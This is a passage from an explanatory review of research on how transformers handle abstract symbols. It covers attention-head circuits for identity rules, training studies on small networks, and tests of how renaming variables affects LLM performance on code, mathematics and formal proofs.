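With these comparisons, Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads in Llama-3.1 70B, which lie mainly in its early, middle and late layers. On the prompt above, they work like this:

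1. **Symbol abstraction heads** compare names within an example. At the final A of A B A, they attend to the first A and pass on mainly where it stands in the example, not which name it is. The position now carries the information that its token fills α.
2. **Symbolic induction heads** work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example, collect its role and predict that the next token will also fill α.
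3. **Retrieval heads** find the token that fills α in the unfinished example, which is E, and raise its score as the next token.

The symbol abstraction heads do roughly what the Abstractor was designed to do, and Yang and colleagues based their hypothesis on the Abstractor. The heads, however, developed through ordinary training on text. The match table describes the same comparison of names.

Single heads had modest effects. The largest were about 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads (multiplying the odds of the other answer by about 1.6), 1 for symbolic induction heads (about 2.7) and 1.2 for retrieval heads (about 3.3). Many heads contribute to the answer. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, it took almost all of the model's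 5,120 heads to get the same result.

The researchers also examined what the heads pass on. They compared each kind of head's outputs across prompts and correlated the similarities with two ideal cases, in which the output depends only on the role or only on the name:

| Heads | Correlation with roles | Correlation with names |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
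| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads pass on some information about names along with the roles. To test whether the role can be read separately, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell α from β using the heads' outputs on one set of names, then tested it on prompts with entirely different names. Its accuracy was 98.63 percent for symbol abstraction heads and 98.10 percent for symbolic induction heads. The model represents the role in nearly the same way for both sets of names, even though the full output varies with the name.

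Symbolic induction heads differ from induction heads. Across all heads, the scores for the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.11. In a test with four-token patterns, the keys and queries of symbolic induction heads reflected a token's position within its example (correlations of 0.73 and 0.63) more than the role before it (0.29 and 0.33). This differs from a direct symbolic counterpart of an induction head, which would match the preceding role as an induction head matches the preceding token.

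### Other models and tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three kinds of head in the same order. The GPT-2 models did poorly, and although they had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval, they had very few symbol abstraction heads for αβα and none for αββ. This fits the proposed circuit, in which the later stages depend on symbol abstraction heads to identify the roles. But the GPT-2 models are also older and mostly smaller than the others, so the comparison can't show which difference explains their poor performance.

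Two other tasks involve more than repetition. In letter-string analogies, the rule is either to advance the last letter, so that [i j k] becomes [i j l], or to move the first letter back, so that [j k l] becomes [i k l]. Llama-3.1 70B solved 99.2 percent of the first kind and 82.0 percent of the second. In verbal analogies, it supplied a correct synonym in 77.0 percent of cases and a correct antonym in 88.4 percent. The researchers again found the three kinds of head in early, middle and late layers.

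However, the individual heads often differed between tasks. Scores for symbol abstraction heads on αβα and αββ had a correlation of 0.20 with those on letter strings and 0.08 with those on verbal analogies. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation between synonyms and antonyms was -0.63. The model seems to reuse a general arrangement more than a single circuit for every rule. The verbal task also depends on what the words mean, so it is not evidence of how the model handles arbitrary names.

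### What more examples change

Llama-3.1 70B needs only two examples, which makes it hard to see how the circuit starts working. Wessel (2026) studied smaller models that need more examples in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Gemma 2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, completes αβα correctly 17 percent of the time after one example, 93 percent after four and 99 percent after ten.

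The additional examples mostly strengthened heads that were already active. For αββ, the effect of the strongest symbolic induction head grew from 0.9 after one example to 7.4 after ten. At least four of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed the same each time the number of examples increased, as did the top retrieval heads. The symbol abstraction heads changed somewhat more.

Wessel then copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none. With no examples, a prompt is just two names and a gap, so the model has no way of knowing which pattern to follow. The table gives the percentage of αβα answers from Gemma 2-2B:

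| Activations copied | Into a prompt with one example | Into a prompt with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1 |
| Retrieval heads only | 67 | 18 |
| All usable stages | 88 | 56 |

For the right-hand column, Wessel copied the outputs of only 16 of the model's 208 heads, seven for symbolic induction and nine for retrieval. The prompt has no complete example, so it has no symbol abstraction outputs to replace. When the activations came from an αββ prompt instead, the model chose the second of the same two names 73 percent of the time.

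In this test, the unfinished example has the same names in both prompts, so a copied retrieval output can include the answer's name. That may explain much of the rise from 17 to 67 percent. A better test of abstraction copies only the outputs of the symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with entirely different names. Llama 3.1-8B got 83 percent correct with this method, the same as when the names matched. In Gemma 2-2B, copying from a prompt with different names gave 69 percent of the improvement seen with matching names, and in Qwen 3-4B it gave about half. Part of the signal in these two models therefore depends on the names.

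A single vector can largely replace the examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the average output of certain heads, called a function vector, can make a model perform a task without examples. Yang and colleagues found that these heads are largely the symbolic induction heads (a correlation of 0.86). Wessel averaged head outputs over many αβα prompts, multiplied the result by 25 and added it to prompts with no examples. Gemma 2-2B then followed αβα 86 percent of the time. Switching off the retrieval heads reduced this to 13 percent, so the model still needed them to turn the role into a name. Switching off the symbolic induction heads reduced it only to 65 percent, and did not reduce it for αββ.

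### When small networks learn roles

Large models train on too much varied text to tell which part produced the circuit. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch so that they could control the data. Each prompt gave a complete example of a pattern followed by an unfinished one, such as A B A C D, where the correct next symbol is C. An earlier small-scale study, *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), had found that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and use it to generate output.

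Li and Webb's main measure is the flip rate. They average the network's activations at the third token over many αβα prompts, and do the same for αββ. Subtracting one average and adding the other should change the role while leaving the information about the name in place. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that fits the other pattern. It rose with every kind of variety they tried:

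| What varied | Low variety | Flip rate | High variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Names | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Names that only ever fill one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Patterns, with 100 names | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the number of names and the number of training prompts together, but Li and Webb used two million training prompts regardless of the number of names, so the additional names must account for the difference. The comparison of patterns is less controlled, because the ten patterns had five tokens each and the original two had three.

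Networks trained on only 200 prompts had a low flip rate, as expected, because they failed on new prompts. Networks trained with 100 names solved new prompts drawn from those names, yet their flip rate was 5 percent when they first became accurate. They seem to have used statistics about particular names. Li and Webb checked this by training networks on data in which each name always filled the same role, then testing them with the roles reversed. Networks trained with 100 names failed this test, while those trained with many more names passed it.

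With 50 or 100 names, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the network had become accurate. With 50 names, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as becoming accurate. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of 12, had a flip rate of 96 percent as soon as it was accurate, possibly because it had too little capacity for the statistical solution. The late improvement is the reverse of what Anand and colleagues saw with random vectors, but both results can be right, because a network may come to represent roles more cleanly for familiar names while losing the ability to handle untrained ones.

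Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might favour abstraction. The flip rate stayed at 100 percent when queries, keys and values shared one matrix, and averaged about 90 percent when a small network replaced the dot products in attention. A fully connected network reached 100 percent in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that variety in the data matters and architecture doesn't. But their fully connected network, like Tong and Pehlevan's, used the same vector for a name at every position, so the conclusion does not extend to the separate inputs in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof of failure.

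These networks reproduced only part of the circuit in large models. They had symbol abstraction heads, all in the first layer, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the final position stored both candidate names in directions that marked their roles, and later layers rotated the vector so that the right name lined up with the output. To follow this change, the researchers trained a classifier on αβα prompts and tested it on αββ prompts. It identified the role perfectly in the first five layers and the right answer perfectly from the eighth layer on. The researchers suspected that a network needs more varied patterns to develop symbolic induction and retrieval heads.

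### Chains of variable assignments

Li and Webb's second task is closer to a program. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", which is the same problem as `a="friendly"; b="tall"; print(b)`. In both cases the network has to link each name to what follows it, which researchers call variable binding. Variety in the data again raised the flip rate.

Programs can also assign one variable to another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs that require following such chains. Each program has 16 assignments and a final query. In shortened form, one might be `b=8`, `q=b`, `z=q`, followed by a query for `z`, whose answer is 8. The chains have up to four steps, and the other assignments form chains that lead elsewhere. The network went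 through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the network answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | with a digit, chosen more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | mostly with the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | by following the chain |

The shortcuts in the middle phase often worked because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Five more training runs with different random seeds showed the same three phases.

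To trace how the final network finds an answer, Wu and colleagues ran each program twice, changing the digit at the start of the chain for the second run, and copied activations between the runs. In the example, information about the 8 moves from `b=8` to the `b` in `q=b`, then to the `q` in `z=q`, and finally to the query. Each step happens in a later layer than the one before. One attention head took part in two successive steps, which suggests that the network partly reuses the same operation.

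The network kept the line-1 shortcut alongside this mechanism but lost the line-2 shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, the network's first layers still send the digit straight to the end of the program. This does no harm in programs of the usual length, so it can't be seen in the test accuracy of 99.9 percent. But when the researchers varied the length from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy on programs with the answer on line 1 dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was further down. When the answer came after line 2, this held even for chains of up to 13 steps, more than three times the longest in training.

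The network keeps names and values partly separate. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in its activations that represent digits and 26 that represent variable names. Exchanging only the digit part between two runs changed the answer as expected 92 percent of the time, and exchanging only the name part did so 87 percent of the time. But the network does not seem to store the whole program in one place. A linear classifier could recover every variable's value from a single activation in at most 8.9 percent of cases.

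Every program uses the same 26 letters, so none of this tests the network on unseen names. The researchers kept 10 percent of the letter-digit combinations out of training, and the network handled these just as well, but recombining familiar names is a weaker test than using unseen ones.

### Symbols that change meaning

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) also reuses a small set of 16 tokens, but gives them new meanings in every problem. Each problem is a list of facts about a group, which is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them to give an element of the set. One example is addition on a three-hour clock, with the elements 0, 1 and 2, where 1 + 2 gives 0. If `k` is 0, `p` is 1 and `c` is 2, the fact 1 + 2 = 0 becomes `pc=k`. In the next problem, `p` might stand for 0, or for an element of a different group. The network therefore can't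 store a token's meaning in its embedding and has to work it out from the facts.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on problems with 200 facts. It became nearly perfect, even on facts that it could not copy from earlier in the problem and on groups with eight elements that were absent from training. Patching and related tests revealed several methods, which the three-element group can illustrate:

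- **Copying.** If the problem already contains `pc=k`, the network repeats it. If it contains only `cp=k`, the network copies that answer instead. One attention head does most of this work.
- **Finding the identity.** The fact `pk=p` shows that `k` leaves other elements unchanged. For `ck=`, one head raises the scores of both `c` and `k`, and another lowers the score of `k`, which leaves `c`.
- **Elimination.** From `pp=c` and `pk=p`, the answer to `pc=` cannot be `c` or `p`, because combining `p` with different elements always gives different results. Only `k` remains.

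Todd and colleagues wrote programs for these methods and for one based on associativity, and found that the programs together could account for most of the problems the network solved. The network was weaker at associativity, solving only about 60 percent of the problems that required it. An example is inferring `xy=z` from `gd=y`, `xg=f` and `fd=z`.

The methods treat tokens as placeholders, though some methods are rough. The copying head raised the score of the token it attended to more than 97 percent of the time, even when that token was the wrong answer. In some groups `ab` and `ba` differ, so using one as the answer for the other is a mistake. The network learned copying before identity and elimination, much as Wu and colleagues' network learned shortcuts before it followed chains.

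Networks trained on arithmetic with tokens whose meanings are fixed often instead build periodic patterns into the embeddings of numbers. This network could not do that because the meanings of its tokens changed. However, it never had to handle a new token, since all 16 appeared throughout training and their vectors could become easy to tell apart.

### Names that patching leaves untested

A patching score is an average, so it can be high even if the circuit fails for some names. Yang and colleagues used 200 prompts for each of their main comparisons, with six names per prompt, so each comparison covers at most 1,200 names. The list of English tokens released with their code has about 72,000, according to Wessel. A circuit that worked for all 1,200 could still fail for some of the other 98 percent. For the analogy tasks, the researchers also used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

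The names in all these experiments were also familiar tokens. Symbol abstraction heads compare names using trained query and key matrices, which may respond poorly to a vector that training has not shaped. Anand and colleagues' syllogism tests with random vectors make this a real possibility. Researchers could check by patching each name separately, including untrained tokens, and reporting the full range of effects. This would still test only a sample of names, so a guarantee for every name has to come from the design of the network, as in Işık and Li's proof.

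Patching also detects only components whose outputs differ between two runs. If a head performs the same necessary computation for αβα and αββ, swapping its outputs between the runs has no effect. Wessel thinks such heads explain why copying all three stages raised accuracy to 88 percent rather than the 99 percent the model reaches with ten examples.

### Whether this is symbol processing

Yang and colleagues argue that the circuit is a form of symbol processing because it has two properties of a symbolic system. It represents a role the same way whichever name fills it, and it uses the role as a pointer to find the name. They see this as evidence that language models do more than imitate statistical patterns, and that abstract reasoning doesn't require built-in symbols. But they believe it partly vindicates the symbolic tradition, since in their reading networks acquire these abilities only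 by developing their own symbol processing.

Li and Webb's networks with 100 names solved new prompts before they had a clear representation of roles, but they needed one when the test reversed the roles. It is therefore more plausible that such a representation is necessary for generalising to names used in new ways than for good performance in general.

Defenders of the symbolic view can accept the circuit. According to Wu and colleagues, some of them grant that a network could behave systematically but say that it would then just be implementing a classical symbolic architecture, so the circuit would confirm their theory. Wu and colleagues stress instead that their network learned variable binding without any built-in operation for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer still has some built-in structure, because attention compares tokens and keeps the keys used for finding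 something separate from the values it returns. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* offers an explanation of both the success of transformers at symbol processing and their significant limits, using a language for writing symbolic programs that borrows from older rule-based AI. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, including Webb, returned to the wider debate in 2026 with *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, in Trends in Cognitive Sciences. Webb also worked on the Abstractor and co-wrote two of the circuit studies, the one by Yang and colleagues and the one with Li.

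Part of the disagreement is about how simple something can be and still count as a variable. In αβα and αββ, α always stands for the first item and β for the second, so "the answer fills α" and "copy the first item" are the same instruction. Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation. A pointer to a column doesn't depend on names, as the test with unseen symbols requires, but it is much simpler than the nested expressions and reusable rules of a programming language. The chains in Wu and colleagues' programs come closer to these, because the value found at one step determines where to look next.

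A computer treats every variable name identically, but the heads in Llama-3.1 70B retain some information about names. The outputs of its symbolic induction heads also matched the ideal pattern for roles less closely when the model answered incorrectly (a correlation of 0.49) than when it answered correctly (0.63). Yang and colleagues leave open whether models carry out symbolic operations or approximate them. They add that people's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, even when its logical form stays the same, so a standard that requires reasoning to ignore content completely might exclude human reasoning too.

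## Renaming tests on large language models

The strict test needs names that occur in no training example. Researchers who train a small network can guarantee this because they choose all its data. Large language models learn from much of the public web, which contains almost every short variable name. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular name or problem was in it. A long random string may well be new, but it consists of familiar tokens, so it is unseen only in the weaker sense.

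Researchers therefore give a model the same problem twice, once with the original names and once with others, and measure how far accuracy falls. This shows how much the model's answers depend on the names, but not whether it can handle names that were absent from its training data.

The result depends on what replaces the original names. Take a function that multiplies two numbers:

| Kind of name | Function |
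|---|---|
| Original | `area(width, height)` returns `width * height` |
| Neutral placeholders | `func0(var0, var1)` returns `var0 * var1` |
| Random strings | `qzxw(vtnp, yrkl)` returns `vtnp * yrkl` |
| Misleading | `difference(start, end)` returns `start * end` |

A descriptive name can carry information that the rest of the code lacks. The names in the original version show that the function computes an area, whereas `func0` could just as well multiply a price by a quantity, so a worse description of the function's purpose after this renaming is no evidence of memorising. But working out the result for 3 and 4 doesn't depend on the name, since all four versions return 12.

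### Describing and completing code

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared original, neutral and misleading names in a test called Face/Off, published in September 2026. They rename only what the code itself defines, so the program runs exactly as before. The misleading names come from an unrelated program, the donor. The four general models they tested (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) are all well behind the best models of 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of them:

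| Task | Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this description fit the code? | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Which of two descriptions fits? | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| Complete the function | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

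When GPT-4o-mini had to judge a single description, neutral names lowered its accuracy by almost 9 percentage points. It still rejected every wrong description, so all the additional errors were rejections of correct ones. One would expect this if renaming removed information, because a model with less evidence that a description fits is more likely to reject it. When the model only had to choose the better of two descriptions, neutral names did not lower its accuracy, so the code without its original names still contained enough information to make that choice.

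Misleading names lowered every model's accuracy on that choice by more than 20 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 52.4 percent, little better than guessing. The wrong option was always the description of the donor program, so the models were following the false names rather than making random errors. Their one-sentence summaries of the code also moved towards the donor program's meaning but stayed closer to the correct one.

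In the completion task, the model must finish a function given its first line and part of its body, without a written description. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with neutral names than with the originals, but its score fell by almost 29 points with misleading names. In this task, names similar in meaning to the originals did more harm than neutral ones. GPT-4o-mini's score, for example, fell to 76.4 percent with similar names. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can introduce new associations, which `var0` does not.

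They also ran a control on 317 variables whose type, such as a list or a number, is evident from the nearby code, renaming only that one variable each time. For the three models in this control, accuracy changed by between -3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Names therefore seem to matter much less when the nearby code makes the type clear. But renaming a single variable is also a milder change than those in the main tests.

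Prompts that warned the models and further training reduced the effect in none of the cases by enough to remove it.

### Predicting what code does

Predicting a program's output is a better test for present purposes, because names add nothing that the task requires. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave small models 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. Fifty computer science students had predicted the outputs of the same functions in an earlier study. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the two strongest models and the students:

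| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

Removing the hints made almost no difference to either model, but false hints lowered their accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The students' accuracy fell much less. Those with the most experience even did better with misleading names than with the originals (55.6 compared with 40.5 percent), though this group was small. The stronger model's accuracy fell mostly in JavaScript, from 58 to 38 percent, compared with 70 to 65 percent in Python. There were only ten functions per language, so a few atypical ones could account for much of that difference.

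Le and colleagues also expected misleading names to make models more confident in their wrong answers. In a separate set of 50 problems, confidence in wrong answers rose for 24 and fell for 26, so there was no general effect.

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) reports the most striking drop. Renaming lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, from 76.49 to 40.20 percent on Java programs from HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems. The model only had to say whether a statement about the program's result was true or false, so guessing would score about 50 percent. To score below that, the model must have systematically chosen the wrong answer or failed to give a usable one, and losing helpful names would not by itself cause either.

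The same model lost less accuracy in other tests. On a second set of programs, CruxEval-X, renaming lowered its accuracy from 83.11 to 74.51 percent. Other ways of disguising the HumanEval-X programs, such as adding code that does nothing, left its accuracy at 70 percent or more. The larger Qwen2.5-14B fell from 94.63 percent on HumanEval-X to an average of 85.31 percent across renaming and three other disguises.

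Rong and colleagues could undo the damage without retraining the model. They first use a program to find the statements that connect the input to the output. While the model writes its answer, they then shift attention towards the tokens in those statements, in about a quarter of the heads in some of the later layers. If $A_k$ is a head's attention weight on token $k$ and $p_k$ is the token's estimated relevance, the new weight is proportional to

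$$A_k\,(p_k+\varepsilon)^\beta$$

where β sets the strength and ε is a tiny number that prevents zeros. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on an irrelevant token and 0.4 on a relevant one, with relevance values of 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the weights become about 0.14 and 0.86.

Steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the renamed HumanEval-X programs to 78.30 percent, slightly above its score with the original names. The model could therefore do the task with the new names, although it did not do so without steering. The comparison slightly favours the steered model, because only that model had help from program analysis.

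### When worse names help

Names can also mislead in ordinary code that nobody has tampered with. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, asked models whether methods from real Java projects implement a particular algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. They then replaced the names with random ones. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and F1 combines the two:

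| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.77 |

All three models did better overall without the original names. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that models may answer "yes" because a method is called `sort`, even if it sorts in some other way, and that random names remove this misleading cue. Two of the models also missed a few more true cases, as one would expect if names sometimes help. The same models can therefore benefit from names and also rely on them too much, and the effect of renaming depends on how reliable the original names were.

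### From school problems to competition mathematics

In mathematics, much of the debate began with *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned grade-school word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The models of the time did worse when the numbers changed, but changing only people's names had less effect. Newer models have long since overtaken those models, and grade-school problems are now too easy to tell the best ones apart.

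One response was to have models remove a problem's specific details before solving it. *AbstRaL*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite problems in abstract form. Given "Ada has 5 apples and buys 3 more", the model replaces the two numbers with placeholders and derives the answer as their sum. The original values go back in at the end. Models trained this way lost less accuracy on altered school problems. However, the model still has to read the original names and numbers to write the abstract version, so they can still cause errors at that step.

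Harder problems leave more room for errors. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students in North America. They renamed the variables in each problem in four ways and tested 18 models. The second column shows what happens to $V$, $r$ and $h$ in a problem about the volume of a buoy. The average drops are in percentage points:

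| New names | Example | Average drop, 18 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | `V`, `r`, `h` | | 78.4% | 51.5% |
| Descriptive | `volume`, `radius`, `altitude` | 0.8 | 75.2% | 52.8% |
| Unrelated words | `calendar`, `monument`, `daybreak` | 2.7 | 74.3% | 47.6% |
| Misleading | `surfacearea`, `perimeterlength`, `depthvalue` | 2.9 | 72.8% | 49.5% |
| Random strings | `mnbvcxza`, `qzxwvtnp`, `yrklsfhd` | 3.2 | 72.9% | 46.8% |

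No model lost more than 5.6 points under any of the four renamings. Misleading names did no more harm than random strings, whereas in code they do far more harm than neutral names. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem usually states what each symbol stands for, so a model doesn't have to infer it from the name. A model asked to describe a program has to infer the program's purpose, and a false name can mislead it.

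Hao and colleagues also rewrote each problem so that the same method leads to a different answer. In the buoy problem, for example, two cones become one. The models' accuracy fell by 10 points on average, about three times the drop from renaming with random strings. But a judging model rated 487 of the rewritten problems as harder than the originals. Among the 537 it rated equally hard, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most harmful renaming. Much of the 10-point drop therefore seems to come from added difficulty.

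Small models can lose much more than this from renaming. On 159 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, GPT-4.1 nano lost 21.4 points when random strings replaced the variables.

Results for newer models are mixed. Hao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. On the 85 with usable results for both versions, random strings lowered its accuracy from 58.8 to 47.1 percent, a larger drop than for any of the 18 earlier models. The drops for the other three renamings were too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. Hao and colleagues also cite Golikov and colleagues, who in 2026 made 13 kinds of change to the text of problems from the AIME, an American high-school contest, and found leading models largely resilient. Those changes go beyond renaming, so the two results do not directly conflict.

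### Equivalent theorems in Lean

In formal mathematics, a computer can check every proof, which removes doubts about grading. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) used 488 problems written in Lean, a formal proof language, with between 5 and 15 equivalent versions of each. The changes include reordering, elementary algebra and different notation, so the study measures sensitivity to wording more broadly than a renaming test does.

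A prover is invariant if its probability of success $s(T)$ is the same for every version of a theorem $T$. None of the three models in the main tests was invariant. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 78.4 percent of the problems in one half of the set as originally written, and 71.1 percent when given a random equivalent version of each. In the other half, its success rate fell from 61.7 to 59.7 percent. In extreme cases, the model failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at an equivalent version.

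This sensitivity also suggests a remedy, which is to divide the attempts among several versions. If the model makes $m$ independent attempts at each of $K$ versions, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(1-s(T_i)\bigr)^{m}$$

Suppose a theorem has two versions, one that the model never proves and one that it proves in half of its attempts. If the model makes eight attempts at a version chosen at random, the probability of at least one proof is about 0.50, because there is a 50% chance of choosing the version it never proves. If it makes four attempts at each version instead, the probability is about 0.94.

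In practice the gain is smaller. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 68.8 percent of the problems in the second half of the set when its 64 attempts were divided among eight versions of each problem, and 66.8 percent when all 64 went to the original. The remedy works because Lean can check which attempts succeeded. Without such a check, using several versions of a question may only produce several different answers.

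### New alphabets and invented languages

A test can also rename a whole alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave GPT models and people letter-string analogies, such as changing [a b c] to [a b d], with the alphabet reordered or its letters replaced by symbols. If the alphabet begins k, d, a, r, for example, the same change turns [k d a] into [k d r]. Because the prompt spells out the new alphabet, this is the original problem with its letters renamed. People continued to do well, while the models' accuracy fell sharply.

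Webb, Holyoak and Lu, whose earlier claims about analogies in language models were at issue, replied that such problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models of the time did poorly. GPT-4 solved the new problems too when it could write and run code to do the counting. A model can thus recognise the relation but fail to carry out the steps. The reply doesn't show that the model could do the whole task unaided, and the GPT models in this dispute are now several generations old.

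Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, invented the rules as well. Their title refers to the view that language models only recombine common patterns in text. They described rules for fictional languages to GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and a version of Llama without instruction training, and gave no examples of correct output. Following the rules meant writing text quite unlike ordinary language.

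In one task, the prompt lists pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might use these pairs only because it has just read them, so the researchers compared three prompts. The table gives the typical (median) share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's output over 50 stories each:

| Prompt | Share of rare pairs |
|---|---|
| Write an ordinary English story | 0% |
| Here is a list of rare pairs, but write an ordinary English story | 0.2% |
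| These pairs are the building blocks of a new language; write a story in it | 56.6% |

The instruction about how to use the list mattered, since the list itself had little effect. Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly. Llama used rare pairs slightly more often when told to write in the new language, but not reliably more often than when it had only seen the list. In other tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb with a special ending, or translate sentences into an invented language. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, including in a language that shared no characters with the prompt.

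The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The search cannot rule out every similar text, but it makes recall of the answers very unlikely. The study mostly measures whether output moves towards a rule, and it does not show that the models followed the rules without errors. Its new rules use familiar characters, so it does not test names that training never shaped.

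### What can explain a drop

A model that has memorised a problem should do worse on an altered version of it. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) tested how large this effect can be by deliberately training a model on Putnam problems until its accuracy on 100 of them rose from 23 to 80 percent. Its accuracy on altered versions of the same problems rose only from 12 to 33 percent, so the gap grew from 11 to 47 percentage points.

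That gap is many times larger than the drops Hao and colleagues found after renaming. The comparison is rough because all 100 altered problems had new wording and 37 also had new numbers. These changes make the paper's main results hard to interpret as a test of names, too. For o1-preview, the strongest model tested, the abstract gives the drop as 46.8 percent of the original score, while the results section gives 17 percent.

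In the other 63 altered problems, the answer stayed the same as in the original. A model that recognised the problem despite its new names could still give a memorised answer. The same is true of the four renamings by Hao and colleagues, so a small drop doesn't rule out recall. Changing the answer prevents this but can make the problem harder, as happened with many of their rewritten problems.

The Lean results give a clearer hint of familiarity with the problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost 7.3 points on the first half of the problem set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, but only 2.0 on the second half, which they keep for final tests. Olejniczak and colleagues take this as a sign that the model depends on the wording of problems that influenced its development. But recall cannot fully explain the results, because the model sometimes proved a new version of a problem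 after failing every attempt at the original.

Misleading cues have the strongest direct support, because the errors go in a predictable direction. Failure to recall the right description would not by itself explain why a model picks the donor program's description. Lost information can explain why neutral names affect a model's descriptions of code, but not its predictions of output, because the renamed code still contains everything needed to predict the output.

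The effect of awkward tokenisation is harder to isolate. Random strings split into more tokens than ordinary words, but in the Putnam problems they lowered the models' scores only slightly more than unrelated words did (3.2 points compared with 2.7), so the extra tokens seem to matter little there. They may matter more in the code of Rong and colleagues, whose renaming turns `binomialCoefficient` into `m_001I1`. Li and colleagues' comparison of naming styles left the size of the effect uncertain. Researchers could isolate it by comparing meaningless names that differ only in how many tokens they contain.

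Some of the change in results after renaming is due to chance. In the Putnam tests, the models failed 30.0 percent of the problems they had previously solved, even when the new names were descriptive. Average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so they must also have solved almost as many problems that they had previously failed. Each model tried each version only once, and a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. With random strings as names, the models failed 35.7 percent of the problems they had previously solved, only 5.7 points more than with descriptive names. Counting every such failure as a failure to handle names would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect.

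Another experiment by Hao and colleagues also suggests that many of these failures have little to do with names. They took renamed problems that a model had failed after solving the original, and gave the model the opening of a solution. An expert's opening helped, although 55 to 60 percent of the failures remained. The opening of the model's own solution to the original, with the names changed to match, made no clear difference. If the main difficulty were linking the new names to their roles, the model's own opening should have helped too. The expert's opening often supplied an idea for approaching the problem, which suggests that the models had trouble finding an approach.

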